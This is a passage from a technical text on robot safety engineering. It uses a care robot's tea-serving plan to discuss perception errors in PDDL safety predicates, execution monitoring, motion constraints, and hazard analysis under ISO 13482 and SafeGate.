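:precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?l) (holding ?r ?k)
                   (not (child-near ?l)))

; safety recorded as a fact
:precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?l) (holding ?r ?k)
                   (clear-of-people ?l))
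```

When the recorded facts are complete and correct, both versions keep the knife away from the child. They differ when the camera's view is blocked and the program records nothing about people near the table.

| Situation | Danger wording | Safety wording |
|---|---|---|
| a child is near and the program records it | rejected | rejected |
| a child is near, but the view is blocked | accepted | rejected |
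| a child is near, but the program reports the table clear | accepted | accepted |
| nobody is near, but the view is blocked | accepted | rejected |

The safety wording causes some needless refusals, as the last row shows. But, as with `non-personal` and Ana's diary, a missing fact can no longer make the checker accept a dangerous plan. If all preconditions and goals are positive facts, removing a fact from `:init` never turns a rejection into an acceptance.

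The danger counter in DESPITE relies on the danger wording. This works in a benchmark, where the facts are complete, but in a home the counter would not count dangers to any child the camera missed.

Rewording the precondition does not help if the perception program writes `(clear-of-people table)` whenever its detector finds no person. If the detector misses a child, the program still records the table as clear, so the closed-world assumption has moved from the domain into the perception program. The program should write the fact only if it has positive evidence, such as a recent image that shows the whole area around the table with nobody in it.

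The error in the third row of the table can still occur, because wording protects against missing facts but not false ones. If the whole area is in view and the detector mistakes a crouching child for a cushion, the program reports that the table is clear and the validator accepts the plan. Only better evidence can protect against this kind of error.

### Six facts at 95%

The four-step tea plan relies on seven of the nine facts in `:init`. One of them, the route from the kitchen to the bedside, comes from the map. Suppose perception supplies the other six and gets each right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all six are right is 0.95⁶, or 73.5%. For all six to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right 99.1% of the time.

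Only some of the remaining 26.5% is dangerous. Leaving out a true fact usually means Ana doesn't get her tea, but adding a false one can get her scalded. An engineer should therefore measure the two error rates separately for each predicate, because a single accuracy figure hides the rate of false additions, which is the one that matters for safety.

Real errors are seldom independent. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) describes a system that first lists the objects in an image and then judges predicates about them, so an error in the list carries over to the facts. Poor light can also spoil several judgements at once. The chance that all six facts are right can therefore range from 70%, if no two errors ever coincide, to 95%, if they always do. Errors with a common cause make a completely correct state more likely than calculated, but they also make asking again much less useful.

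The robot in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) asks a vision-language model each question in five different wordings and takes the majority answer. If each answer were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 99.1% of the time. But all five questions concern the same image, so if the saucer looks like a lid from that angle, rewording is unlikely to help. So when the answers agree, the system also asks whether the view shows enough to decide, and if it doesn't, the robot looks from somewhere else.

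### How well models judge predicates

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) measured how well vision-language models supply facts to a classical planner. The models answered yes-or-no questions about images, first to establish the initial state and then to check each action's preconditions and effects. One set of tasks involved stacking coloured blocks, and the other took place in a simulated home.

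The stronger models were almost perfect at judging whether one block was on, left of or right of another. In the home, even the strongest were right less than 90% of the time about whether objects were next to each other, whether a container was open and whether something was within reach. A task could need up to 120 such judgements. If each were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, all 120 would be right only 30% of the time.

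The five best open models, used this way, solved an average of 46% of the block tasks but only 5% of the household ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 also did better with blocks than in the home. Newer models probably judge better, but the household result is a reason not to infer accuracy in a bedroom from accuracy on a tidy table. The household scores may even be too high, because the simulator supplied correct facts about things outside the camera's view.

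When the same models chose actions directly, without a planner, they solved 34% of the household tasks. Merler and colleagues replaced one model's camera image with a blank one, and its average success rate stayed at 24%. The model had apparently been relying on what is usual in a home, which is risky when a fact matters for safety. There is usually no child near the table, so a model that relies on this could miss a child who is there.

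The planner reached a dead end when the recorded facts wrongly marked a precondition as false, and the robot kept attempting an impossible action when they wrongly marked one as true. The simulator rejected such actions and left the room unchanged, but nothing in Ana's bedroom would stop the robot from handing over an open cup.

False facts can also make the operators wrong. *SkillWrapper* (2025) presents a system that learns operators from a robot's own trials, with GPT-5 judging from camera images which predicates hold. The proof that the learned model's error shrinks towards zero assumes that those judgements are correct.

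### Learning the safety predicates

A general model may never have learned what "close to a person" should mean for a robot with scissors. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents NEUPRO, a system that trains a network to judge such predicates. The safety rules stay in hand-written logic, and the network learns only the link between images and predicates.

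An object detector first finds the objects in an image. A small network then gives each possible fact a value between 0 and 1, and a program combines these values according to the rules. It multiplies values joined by "and", as if they were independent probabilities. If "the robot is holding scissors" has the value 0.9 and "the scissors are close to a person" has 0.8, the program assigns 0.72 to the rule that this combination is unsafe.

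Every operation in this calculation is differentiable, so training can use errors in the final verdict to correct the network's values for individual facts. People therefore need to label only whether a scene satisfies a rule, not every predicate. But a correct verdict doesn't prove that each predicate is right. For example, the network could learn to give "close" a high value only when the whole scene is dangerous, and "holding" a high value every time.

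On real robot images covering seven kinds of hazard, NEUPRO classified 92% of the scenes correctly, compared with 55% for Qwen3.5, a general model with 9 billion parameters. Much of this gap probably comes from NEUPRO's training on similar scenes, since ordinary classifiers trained separately for each hazard scored between 79% and 98%. The test of individual predicates used only five images per predicate, far too few to establish the accuracy that a safety fact needs.

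In one test, most of Qwen3.5's errors were dangerous. Without the rules in its prompt, it classified a hard object held over a laptop as safe every time, and a sharp object held close to a person as safe 96% of the time. NEUPRO made no errors in these cases.

To use NEUPRO in a symbolic check, an engineer would have to choose a threshold above which a value becomes a fact. The theorem would then hold relative to the facts that passed, and the evidence that those facts are true would be measured error rates. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that NEUPRO has no information about an object the detector misses. Its rule about scissors depends on detecting a person nearby, so it doesn't apply when the detector misses that person, which is the same problem as with the danger wording.

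### Planning for several possible states

A program can also keep probabilities instead of reducing every answer to yes or no. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026), the program reads the probabilities that GPT-4.1 assigns to the answers "true", "false" and "null", where "null" means that the image doesn't settle the question. If "null" is the most likely answer, the program enters 0.5 for that observation, which leaves its earlier estimate unchanged. Otherwise, it uses the relative probabilities of "true" and "false".

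The program multiplies the probabilities of the individual facts to get the probability of each complete state, and rules out impossible states, such as those that put one object in two places. It collects the most likely states until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold. A planner then looks for one plan that works from every collected state. In one task, a bowl may be inside a closed cabinet, so the plan has the robot open the cabinet before fetching the bowl, which works wherever the bowl is.

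The test used household tasks from ViPlan without the simulator's information about hidden objects. The single-state method below marks each fact as either true or false.

| Tasks | Success, several states (%) | Success, single state (%) | Valid first plan, several states (%) | Valid first plan, single state (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | 86.7 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 40.0 |
| medium | 57.1 | 21.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
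| hard | 66.7 | 0.0 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

The sample was small, and Azran and colleagues left out kinds of task on which their planning software sometimes never finished. The method succeeded far more often overall, but on medium and hard tasks its first plan was valid no more often than the single-state method's. The gain on those tasks must have come from the robot updating its estimates and replanning after it set off, so a single check before the robot moves does not provide that benefit.

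In typed STRIPS with only positive preconditions and goals, a validator can check a plan against many possible initial states in a single run by starting the ordinary check from the facts that all the states share. An action adds and deletes the same facts whatever state it starts from, so a precondition holds in every case only if an earlier step added it or every initial state contained it, and no step in between deleted it.

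If the robot has no record of whether Ana's cup has a lid, the shared facts include neither `lidded` nor `unlidded`, so no plan works. An author could add an operator `ensure-lid`, with a routine that fits a lid only if one is missing. The operator would need neither fact as a precondition, and the cup would have a lid afterwards either way. The domain that Azran and colleagues used gets this kind of flexibility from conditional effects.

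If the estimated probabilities are right, a plan accepted by this method is valid with at least the threshold probability. This guarantee can be too weak for a rare danger. Suppose the program assigns a 4% probability to a child being near the table and treats every other fact as certain. The state without a child then has a probability of 96%. At a threshold of 95%, the collection contains only that state, so a plan that leaves the knife on the table passes. Safety facts therefore need a separate, stricter threshold.

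Azran and colleagues also prove that the collection contains the true state if the errors for all the facts add up to less than the threshold. The error for a fact is the probability assigned to its wrong value. Six facts with errors of 0.05 each add up to 0.30, which is below the threshold of 0.95. But if the program assigns a probability of 0.99 to the saucer being a lid, that error alone exceeds the threshold, and the guarantee no longer applies.

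Repeated looks can make such a mistake worse. The program combines observations by multiplying their odds, so one 80% answer gives odds of 4 to 1, and five identical answers give 1,024 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%, even if all five images show the same saucer from the same angle. Azran and colleagues prove that enough observations lead to a plan that works from the true state, but they assume that every informative answer favours the truth, which is not the case for the saucer.

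### Exploring before planning

In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026), the robot gathers evidence before it plans. A vision-language model chooses where to go, what to open and when to look more closely, and proposes facts from each image. A separate program accepts a proposed relation, such as "the apple is in the fridge", only if several viewpoints support it or an interaction, such as briefly picking up the object, confirms it. An unsupported proposal can only lead the robot to look again.

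Once the robot has the facts it needs, the system plans from that state, and a program limits the language model to actions whose preconditions hold. With models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, the system completed 94.5% to 99.5% of 200 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator, and 90.3% to 97.8% of 134 tasks in ALFWorld, another household simulator. When the largest model chose each action directly from the camera image, it completed only 62.5% of the VirtualHome tasks and 26.9% of the ALFWorld tasks.

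Almost all the remaining failures came from exploration. In VirtualHome, exploration caused every failure, an average of 2.3% of tasks. In ALFWorld, 4.5% of tasks failed during exploration and another 1.0% during planning. Typically, the model overlooked a small, inconspicuous object, such as a fork on a tabletop of similar colour.

Albinhassan and colleagues state that a plan will work in the environment if the domain is sound and the robot has identified the objects correctly. Exploration does not change this guarantee, but it makes those conditions hold more often, which seems to be the most useful thing a perception system can do for a symbolic check.

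The system would need two changes before a care robot could use it. It looks only for facts that the goal requires, and serving tea or putting down a knife doesn't require finding a child. An engineer would have to add safety facts to the facts it looks for, so that the robot keeps exploring until it has evidence for `(clear-of-people table)`. The robot also opens things and picks them up before there is a plan to check. This is harmless in a simulator, but lifting Ana's open cup to find out where it stands could spill it, so exploratory actions need preconditions and a check of their own.

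### Facts that go out of date

Exploration takes time, so the first facts the robot records may be false by the time it records the last. How quickly a fact becomes outdated depends on the predicate. A cup on the kitchen counter may stay there for an hour, while a child can reach the table in two seconds.

A simple remedy is to store a time with each fact and set an age limit for each predicate, perhaps ten minutes for `item-at` and one second for `clear-of-people`. When a fact expires, the program removes it from the state. Whether this is safe depends on how the predicate is worded. Removing an old `(clear-of-people table)` makes the validator reject the plan until the robot looks again, but removing an old `(child-near table)` makes it accept the plan, even though the child may still be there. The age must also count from when the camera took the image, because if a model takes three seconds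 to answer, its answer is already three seconds old when it arrives.

An age limit treats a fact as fully reliable until it suddenly expires. Distances allow a gradual version, in which the arm stays further away from an unidentified object as the last observation gets older. Let *p* be the estimated probability that the object is part of a person, *p*₀ a cautious default and *p*ₗ the estimate just after the last image. At age *t*,

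*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ + (*p*ₗ − *p*₀) e^(−*t*/*τ*)

where *τ* sets how fast the old evidence loses its weight. Suppose the arm must stay 5 cm from an object and 50 cm from a person, with the distance rising in proportion to *p* in between. With *p*ₗ = 0.1, *p*₀ = 0.7 and *τ* = 2 seconds, the required distance is 9.5 cm just after the image, about 27 cm two seconds later and about 35 cm after six seconds.

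If the last image showed a person, the formula starts *p* near 1 and lets it fall towards 0.7, so the arm may move closer although nobody has checked that the person has left. Setting *p*₀ to 1 prevents this, and the distance then grows towards the full 50 cm whenever new images stop arriving.

Such a margin makes stale information less dangerous, but it doesn't correct false facts in `:init`, and it helps only with dangers that distance reduces. It can't help with `(ready ana)`, because the robot has to bring the cup within Ana's reach to serve the tea. The robot needs that fact only at the last step, perhaps two minutes after the validator accepted the plan, so it has to check again at the bedside that Ana is ready.

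## From an accepted plan to physical movement

Even if every fact in `:init` is true when the robot sets off, Ana gets her tea safely only if the robot performs the action each step names and nothing else changes the facts in the meantime. In typed STRIPS, an action takes no time and always succeeds, but a real handover takes several seconds, during which the cup can slip or Ana can move.

### Inside a single step

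In the tea domain, `serve` changes the state from the robot holding the cup to Ana having it. On a real arm, the same step has at least four phases.

| Phase of `serve` | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| the arm carries the cup towards Ana | it passes over her face, or moves so fast that the cup hits her |
| Ana takes hold of the cup | she lies back, or grips only the lid |
| the gripper opens | it opens before she has a firm hold, and the cup falls |
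| the arm withdraws | a finger of the gripper catches her sleeve |

The recorded state stays the same until the step ends, so the domain cannot distinguish a slow, wide approach from one that swings the cup past Ana's face. It also doesn't represent how hard the gripper squeezes, and `(ready ana)` applies only to the moment before the step begins.

`pick-up` always adds `(holding robot1 tea)`, even if the gripper closes beside the cup. A program that relied on the recorded state would then send the robot to the bed to hold out an empty gripper. Physical failures of this general kind also ended some of the accepted plans in Xu and colleagues' block-stacking trials.

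### Motion policies that follow the scene, not the instruction

Engineers can write the routine behind each operator by hand, but many now train a vision-language-action model instead, a network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs arm movements. A program turns `(pick-up robot1 tea kitchen)` into a sentence such as "pick up the tea", but the model might not follow that instruction.

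Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested five such models, mostly in simulation. When π0.5 was instructed not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 trials, and it succeeded in 86.7% with the ordinary instruction. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completed 96% of trials when the scene made the task obvious, but only 12% when the scene allowed several tasks. When the instruction named the wrong object in the obvious scenes, X-VLA still did the original task in 60% to 90% of trials. A simple classifier could tell the kinds of instruction apart from the models' internal activity, so the words did affect that activity. But in most of the models, the words guided behavior only when the image left the goal open.

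Other tests had similar results. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a model reached for a bottle of salad dressing in its usual place after the testers had removed it, and it carried out the usual task when the instruction was "xxx". *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without any instructions succeeded on 44.6% of trials across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them. These models were trained on a limited range of scenes and tasks, and more varied training may well make them follow instructions better.

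Suppose Ana's tea is usually by the kettle, but today a neighbour's coffee is there and the tea is by the sink. The plan names the tea, and the validator accepts it. A policy trained in that kitchen may still pick up the cup by the kettle, and the recorded state will then contain `(holding robot1 tea)` even though the robot is holding the coffee. Correcting the policy in words may not help, so the robot has to check which cup it picked up. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026), rerunning a failed attempt with a verbal correction succeeded less often than rerunning it without one. For the same reason, adding "don't spill" to the instruction is no safeguard.

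### Execution monitoring on Shakey

Execution monitoring means comparing the plan with the room while the robot carries it out, and it is almost as old as STRIPS. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes PLANEX1, a program that supervised plans on Shakey, the wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. A follow-up, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972), states that at every step such a program must be able to work out whether the plan has produced the expected results so far, which part of it still needs doing, and whether the robot can do that part in the current state.

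PLANEX answers all three with sets of facts called kernels. The kernel for step *i* contains everything that must be true for the rest of the plan to work from there. A program computes the kernels backwards from the goal *G* of an *n*-step plan:

*K*ₙ₊₁ = *G*

*K*ᵢ = pre(*a*ᵢ) ∪ (*K*ᵢ₊₁ − add(*a*ᵢ))

Each kernel therefore holds the step's own preconditions, plus any fact that a later step or the goal needs and this step does not supply. The four-step tea plan has five kernels. The first four contain `(beside bedside ana)` and `(ready ana)`, which the table omits.

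| Kernel | Other facts in it | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| *K*₅ | `(has ana tea)` | none, the task is done |
| *K*₄ | `(robot-at robot1 bedside)` `(holding robot1 tea)` `(lidded tea)` | `serve` |
| *K*₃ | `(robot-at robot1 kitchen)` `(holding robot1 tea)` `(lidded tea)` `(connected kitchen bedside)` | `move` |
| *K*₂ | `(robot-at robot1 kitchen)` `(item-at tea kitchen)` `(gripper-empty robot1)` `(lidded tea)` `(connected kitchen bedside)` | `pick-up` |
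| *K*₁ | as *K*₂, but with `(unlidded tea)` instead of `(lidded tea)` | `fit-lid` |

Before every action, the program looks for the highest-numbered kernel whose facts are all true:

```
run(plan)
 1  compute the kernels K[1] ... K[n+1]
 2  observe the room and update the state s
 3  if every fact in K[n+1] is in s, stop: the task is done
 4  find the largest i for which every fact in K[i] is in s
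 5  if there is none, hold still, get a new plan, check it and start again
 6  if step i has already failed too often, hold still and call for help
 7  carry out step i, then go back to line 2
```

If the gripper misses the cup, the tea is still on the counter and the gripper is still empty, so *K*₂ is the highest true kernel and the robot tries `pick-up` again. If a carer has meanwhile given Ana the tea, *K*₅ is true and the robot stops. If the lid comes off while the robot is holding the cup in the kitchen, no kernel is true. PLANEX would then call STRIPS to find a plan that makes any one of the kernels true. Here a single `put-down` makes *K*₁ true, and the robot continues with the old plan from there.

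Line 6 adds a limit on repetition, which the printed algorithm lacks. Without it, a robot that could not grip a wet cup would keep knocking against hot tea.

In Fikes's worked example, the robot has to push three boxes together, but its model of the rooms has several errors. It bumps into a box missing from the model, photographs it, adds it to the model and tries again. It then finds that two of the boxes are already side by side and skips the step that would have pushed them together. When it finds a door closed, it plans a detour through two others.

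Fikes noted that a true kernel guarantees success only if the actions have the effects listed in their descriptions. Monitoring lets the robot notice when this assumption fails after one step instead of four, but it can't undo a spill.

A new plan made after an accident also needs the full symbolic check, but the check rejects only what the domain forbids. If the lid comes off at the bedside, the shortest repair in the original tea domain is to put the open cup down next to Ana and fit a lid there. The validator accepts this plan unless the domain's author has closed the `put-down` loophole.

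### Monitoring with cameras and language models

PLANEX depended on its action routines to correct the model. In newer systems, a vision-language model judges from camera images whether each fact holds. The robot in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* checks an action's preconditions, carries out the action and then checks that its added effects hold. If a check fails, the robot corrects the state and makes a new plan. Of 100 trials of household tasks on a real robot, 72 included at least one unexpected situation, such as a failed grasp or an object that someone had moved. The robot completed 88 of the 100 trials, and two competing systems completed 76 and 69.

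Checking effects mattered more than checking preconditions. In simulation, the system completed 66.5% of tasks with both checks, 53.0% with effects only and 41.5% with preconditions only. The experimenters had made half of all grasps and cuts fail, and such failures can be detected only after the action. Specific questions such as "Is the robot holding the cup?" worked better than asking whether the action had succeeded.

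This method tests only the next action's preconditions, so the robot wouldn't learn that Ana had lain back until it reached her bedside. With kernels and a camera in her room, it could find out before leaving the kitchen, because `(ready ana)` is in each of the first four kernels. Without the camera, the robot can't see Ana from the kitchen and would have to rely on an old record until it reached her.

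The published procedure also needs a change for safety facts. If the robot runs out of viewpoints, it accepts the latest majority answer even when the evidence is unclear. For `lidded`, an unclear answer should count as no. *Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) gives each condition three outcomes instead of two, and treats ambiguity that persists after a few attempts as a failure. That system also tries a local repair, such as gripping the object from another side, before it revises the whole plan. *PLanAR* (2026) replans immediately from a PDDL problem rewritten to match what the camera now shows.

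A new plan isn't always the best response. When a person blocks the way, the robot Stefanakos describes can take another route, ask the person to move, or wait.

### Watching a step while it runs

All these checks happen between actions. *FRAMES* (2026) describes a monitor for humanoid robots that also checks during them. Each skill has preconditions, a success condition and failure conditions. While the skill runs, the monitor repeatedly classifies it as in progress, successful or failed, and a failure interrupts it. For `serve`, the failure conditions could include Ana lying back or the cup tilting.

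An interruption can leave the robot in a situation that no operator describes, with the cup half in Ana's hand. Splitting the handover at its most dangerous moment helps:

```
(:action offer
  :parameters (?r - robot ?d - hot-drink ?p - person ?l - location)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?l) (beside ?l ?p) (holding ?r ?d)
                     (lidded ?d) (ready ?p))
  :effect (gripped ?p ?d))

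(:action release
  :parameters (?r - robot ?d - hot-drink ?p - person ?l - location)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?l) (beside ?l ?p) (holding ?r ?d)
                     (lidded ?d) (ready ?p) (gripped ?p ?d))
  :effect (and (has ?p ?d) (gripper-empty ?r)
               (not (holding ?r ?d)) (not (gripped ?p ?d))))
```

The validator assumes that Ana grips the cup after `offer`. The monitor then tests this, for example by measuring whether she is taking the cup's weight. The gripper stays closed until this test passes.

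This approach can be too slow for some hazards. A cup that slips half a metre above the bed lands in about a third of a second, and a vision-language model may need longer than that to answer one question. Hazards this fast need a layer that acts directly on the arm's commands.

### VoiceGuard: limits on a request and a spoken stop

Xiao and Cossovich (2026), in *VoiceGuard*, built a voice interface for a small arm mounted on a wheelchair. A language model turns a spoken request into a structured record, such as "target: cup, destination: mouth". A program with fixed rules then makes five checks before the arm moves:

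1. The record has the right form.
2. The target and destination are present and unambiguous.
3. A trained skill exists for the task, and the user is allowed to request it.
4. The arm is ready, the target is visible and nobody has interrupted.
5. Step size, speed and reach are within set limits.

The system responds to a vague request such as "bring that" with a question and does nothing in response to a remark made to a carer. Each motion policy is trained for one target and one destination and always receives the same instruction, so it never has to interpret free speech. This avoids much of the trouble with policies that ignore the words they are given, but each skill requires 50 new demonstrations.

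A separate detector on the device listens for "stop" and halts the arm without using the language model or the network. It worked in all 20 trials, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds after the end of the word. An arm moving at 25 cm a second travels about 5 cm in that time. With only 20 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. The system handled 55 of 60 spoken commands correctly and completed 16 of 20 deliveries. Missed grasps caused most of the failed deliveries. One of the inventors spoke the 60 commands, and only lab members took part in the tests. A study with wheelchair users was still under ethics review.

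A typed STRIPS domain cannot express speed, reach or an interruption at any moment. But VoiceGuard does not record whether the cup has a lid, which a STRIPS domain can easily express, so the two kinds of check complement each other. The limits apply to the request before the arm moves, and an engineer who reuses the design should also apply them to every command the policy produces. The stop works only if the user can speak clearly and notices the danger in time. It also freezes the arm in place, which helps little if the cup is already tipping.

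### E2-CARE: constraints on every movement

*Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents E2-CARE, a caregiving system that constrains the arm's commands. A PDDL planner chooses the sequence of skills, and each skill then runs under constraints on distance, region, orientation and velocity. For example, a knife near a person is much more dangerous when the blade points at them than when it points away, but the PDDL fact `(holding robot1 knife)` is the same in both cases.

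Each constraint requires a number *h* to stay at or above zero. For a minimum distance, *h* is the current distance to the person minus the minimum. The controller also limits how fast *h* may shrink, and the limit tightens as *h* gets smaller. Suppose the cup must stay 10 cm from Ana's face, and *h* may shrink each second by at most its current value. The cup may then approach at up to 30 cm a second when it is 40 cm away and 5 cm a second when it is 15 cm away, and at 10 cm it may come no closer. In every control cycle, the program finds the command closest to the one the skill proposed that satisfies all the hard constraints. It may relax soft constraints, such as not blocking the view of the television, but tries to relax them as little as possible.

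People write the hard constraints in advance, and a language model proposes the soft ones for each skill. For cutting with a knife, the listed hard constraints are joint limits, no self-collision, and a distance of 10 cm from any human. The blade's direction is not listed, so it seems to be a soft constraint, which the model can omit and the controller can relax. With a perfect description of the scene, the system found 89% to 95% of the constraints that human annotators had listed.

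Wu and colleagues tested the system in 130 simulated homes and measured how much of the time it satisfied every hard and soft constraint. It did so 96.1% of the time when feeding someone who was watching television, compared with 34.8% for the same skills without constraints. When washing someone in bed, the situation most like Ana's, it did so only 65.9% of the time. Perfect perception raised that to 73.5%, so most of the shortfall has other causes. In a small study with real robots, participants rated the system highly for perceived safety, but each scenario had only five participants, all aged 20 to 26.

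The guarantee behind the hard constraints covers only the robot's motion, because the formula for how fast *h* changes includes nothing else. If Ana suddenly sits up towards the arm, the distance shrinks even though the arm stays within its limit. The robot detects this and backs away. Its person detector takes about 4 milliseconds, but a camera running at 30 images a second supplies a new image only every 33 milliseconds. The robots also stop when the measured force exceeds a threshold, which limits the harm after contact.

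E2-CARE covers the arm's path, its speed and the direction of a tool, which typed STRIPS leaves out. It does not detect that the arm has picked up the neighbour's coffee. Wu and colleagues also note that every constraint must hold throughout a skill, so E2-CARE cannot yet express rules with "until" or "eventually". The most important rule of a handover is to keep the gripper closed until Ana has hold of the cup. The plan still has to provide that rule, as it does with `offer` and `release`.

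### EvoPlan: rules about movement over time

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks mobile robots against rules over time. A language model proposes a plan and VAL checks it. Navigation software then turns each driving action into a series of points. A program tests these points before the robot moves, and the measured path while it drives, against a rule in signal temporal logic, which applies "always" and "eventually" to measured quantities such as speed and distance.

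The rule comes from recordings of robots that people steered along pavements. The recordings contain only acceptable driving, so the researchers altered them to create bad examples, such as speeding or crowding a pedestrian, and searched for a formula that separates the good examples from the bad. The resulting formula has 17 parts, one of which requires the robot to always stay at least 0.48 m from obstacles and people. The test also measures by how much a route passes or fails. A route that comes no closer than 0.60 m passes by 0.12 m, and one that comes as close as 0.40 m fails by 0.08 m. After a failure, the program adds a fact such as `route-blocked` to the PDDL problem and requests a new plan.

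In a simulator with people walking about, the rule reduced the share of runs that ended in a collision from 38.1% to 18.5% for one navigation policy and from 30.1% to 5.2% for another, with almost no change in how often they reached their goal. But it flagged only 52% of 1,696 contacts with people recorded in that simulator, and it raised a false alarm in 22% of the stretches without contact.

On a real robot, a simple distance monitor with a 1 m limit replaced the learned rule. The robot issued a new route a median of 220 milliseconds after someone came too close, while the language model took a median of 18 seconds to repair a plan. The closest recorded approach was about 2.5 cm, without contact. An 18-second delay is acceptable for a robot that can stop and wait in a corridor, but not for an arm holding a hot cup over someone's lap.

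In simulated missions to find an object, the system completed four of five trials of one kind and three of five of another. Every plan was valid, and the failures occurred because the navigation software could not get the robot to the next point. EvoPlan covers speed, distance and time to collision while driving, but not arm movements. After each movement, it records the effects listed in the domain without checking that they occurred. Anyone who extended it to `pick-up` would have to add that check, or the robot would again hold out an empty gripper. The distance rule applies to every movement, so it would also need an exception, because a robot that stays 48 cm away from Ana may be unable to hand her the tea.

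## Missing hazards and unnecessary refusals

Even if the robot starts from correct facts and carries out an accepted plan exactly, Ana can still burn her mouth, because the tea domain has a predicate for the lid but none for the temperature of the tea. Whoever writes the domain needs a way to find such gaps before someone gets hurt. But each new safety rule also makes the validator reject more plans, including some harmless ones, and Ana depends on the robot for her drinks.

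### Listing hazards with ISO 13482

Machine designers usually look for hazards by working through a standard list, so the result depends less on what occurs to them. For a robot like Ana's, the list is in ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The standard covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servant robots like Ana's, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. It excludes medical devices, so it doesn't cover a feeding arm sold as one. ISO also warned that there were not yet any exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from impacts.

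In June 2026 the 2014 edition was still in force, and the final draft of its replacement, ISO's *Robotics*, was awaiting approval. The replacement covers service robots in homes and businesses. It may have come out since, because a webinar from the testing company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to an "EN ISO 13482:2026".

An earlier draft of the new edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), has a separate heading for each kind of hazard. The table applies six of these headings to Ana's tea.

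| Hazard in the 2024 draft | Question for the tea robot | Where to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| extreme temperatures | Can the tea burn her mouth? | a precondition of `serve` |
| instability while carrying loads | Can the robot tip over on the way? | the base and its speed limits |
| physical contact | Can the gripper pinch her fingers? | force limits |
| mental stress | Does the approaching arm frighten her? | a spoken warning, and `ready` |
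| autonomous decisions | Can the robot bring the wrong cup? | a check after `pick-up` |
| power failure or shutdown | Does the cup fall if the power fails? | a gripper that stays closed without power |

Only some of these hazards belong in a planning domain. For most hazards, the draft covers inherently safe design first, then safeguards, then information for users. A precondition is a safeguard. A drinks machine that released only cooled tea would be an inherently safe design and would protect Ana even if the validator failed.

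### From a hazard to a precondition

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) uses three terms from ISO 12100, a general standard on machine safety. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as hot tea. A hazardous situation exposes a person to a hazard, as when Ana holds a cup of scalding tea. Harm is the burn that may follow. A planning domain can prevent a hazardous situation, such as open tea at the bedside, if the domain's author guards every operator that can bring it about.

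Here the situation is `(has ana tea)` while the tea is too hot, and only `serve` adds `has`. The author therefore declares a new predicate and makes it a precondition of `serve`:

```
; under :predicates
(cool-enough ?d - hot-drink)     ; below the agreed temperature

; in serve
:precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?l) (beside ?l ?p) (holding ?r ?d)
                   (lidded ?d) (ready ?p) (cool-enough ?d))

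; a new operator
(:action let-cool
  :parameters (?r - robot ?d - hot-drink ?l - location)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?l) (item-at ?d ?l))
  :effect (cool-enough ?d))
```

Without `let-cool`, no plan could serve tea that starts out too hot. The operator's routine waits until a thermometer reads below the limit, so the author doesn't have to guess how long a cup takes to cool. A nurse should choose the limit. No operator deletes `cool-enough`, which is correct unless someone tops up the cup.

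The validator now rejects the original four-step plan at `serve` and accepts it with `let-cool` added at the start. But the `put-down` loophole has returned, because a plan can still leave scalding tea to cool beside Ana. As with open cups, the remedy is to let the robot put a scalding drink down only where nobody can reach it.

### SafeGate

Obi and colleagues built SafeGate, which looks for hazards in a command before any planner sees it. A language model receives the command, a description of the room, a profile of the user and a list of the robot's abilities. It fills in a grid of 12 cells. The rows are the task itself, the surroundings and the user, and the columns are four kinds of hazard:

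- physical, such as a scald;
- psychological, including fear and loss of privacy or dignity;
- operational, where the task exceeds the robot's abilities;
- consequential, where the action goes well but leaves something dangerous behind.

For Ana's tea, the task row would list the hot liquid, and the user row might list the question of whether she can swallow thin liquids safely. A heading about temperature would not lead an engineer to that question. The psychological column matters too, because the planners tested on DESPITE overlooked social dangers more often than physical ones.

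A second stage matches each hazard to a template from a hand-written library, which contains the conditions that prevent it. Fixed rules then decide what happens, and the first that applies wins:

1. If a severe hazard cannot be prevented, reject the command.
2. If it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented, ask the user.
3. If a hazard has no template, stop until someone writes one.
4. If information critical to safety is missing, ask the user.
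5. If the model is unsure about a critical hazard, ask the user.
6. Otherwise, authorise the command.

For an authorised command, the program collects the conditions from the matching templates. Some must hold before a particular action, like preconditions in PDDL, and others must hold in every state. The program rejects a plan that still breaks these conditions after a set number of repairs, and a monitor tests the conditions again while the robot moves.

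The third rule is SafeGate's best protection against missing predicates. It stops the robot if the model detects a hazard that the library doesn't cover, but it can't protect against hazards that the model also misses.

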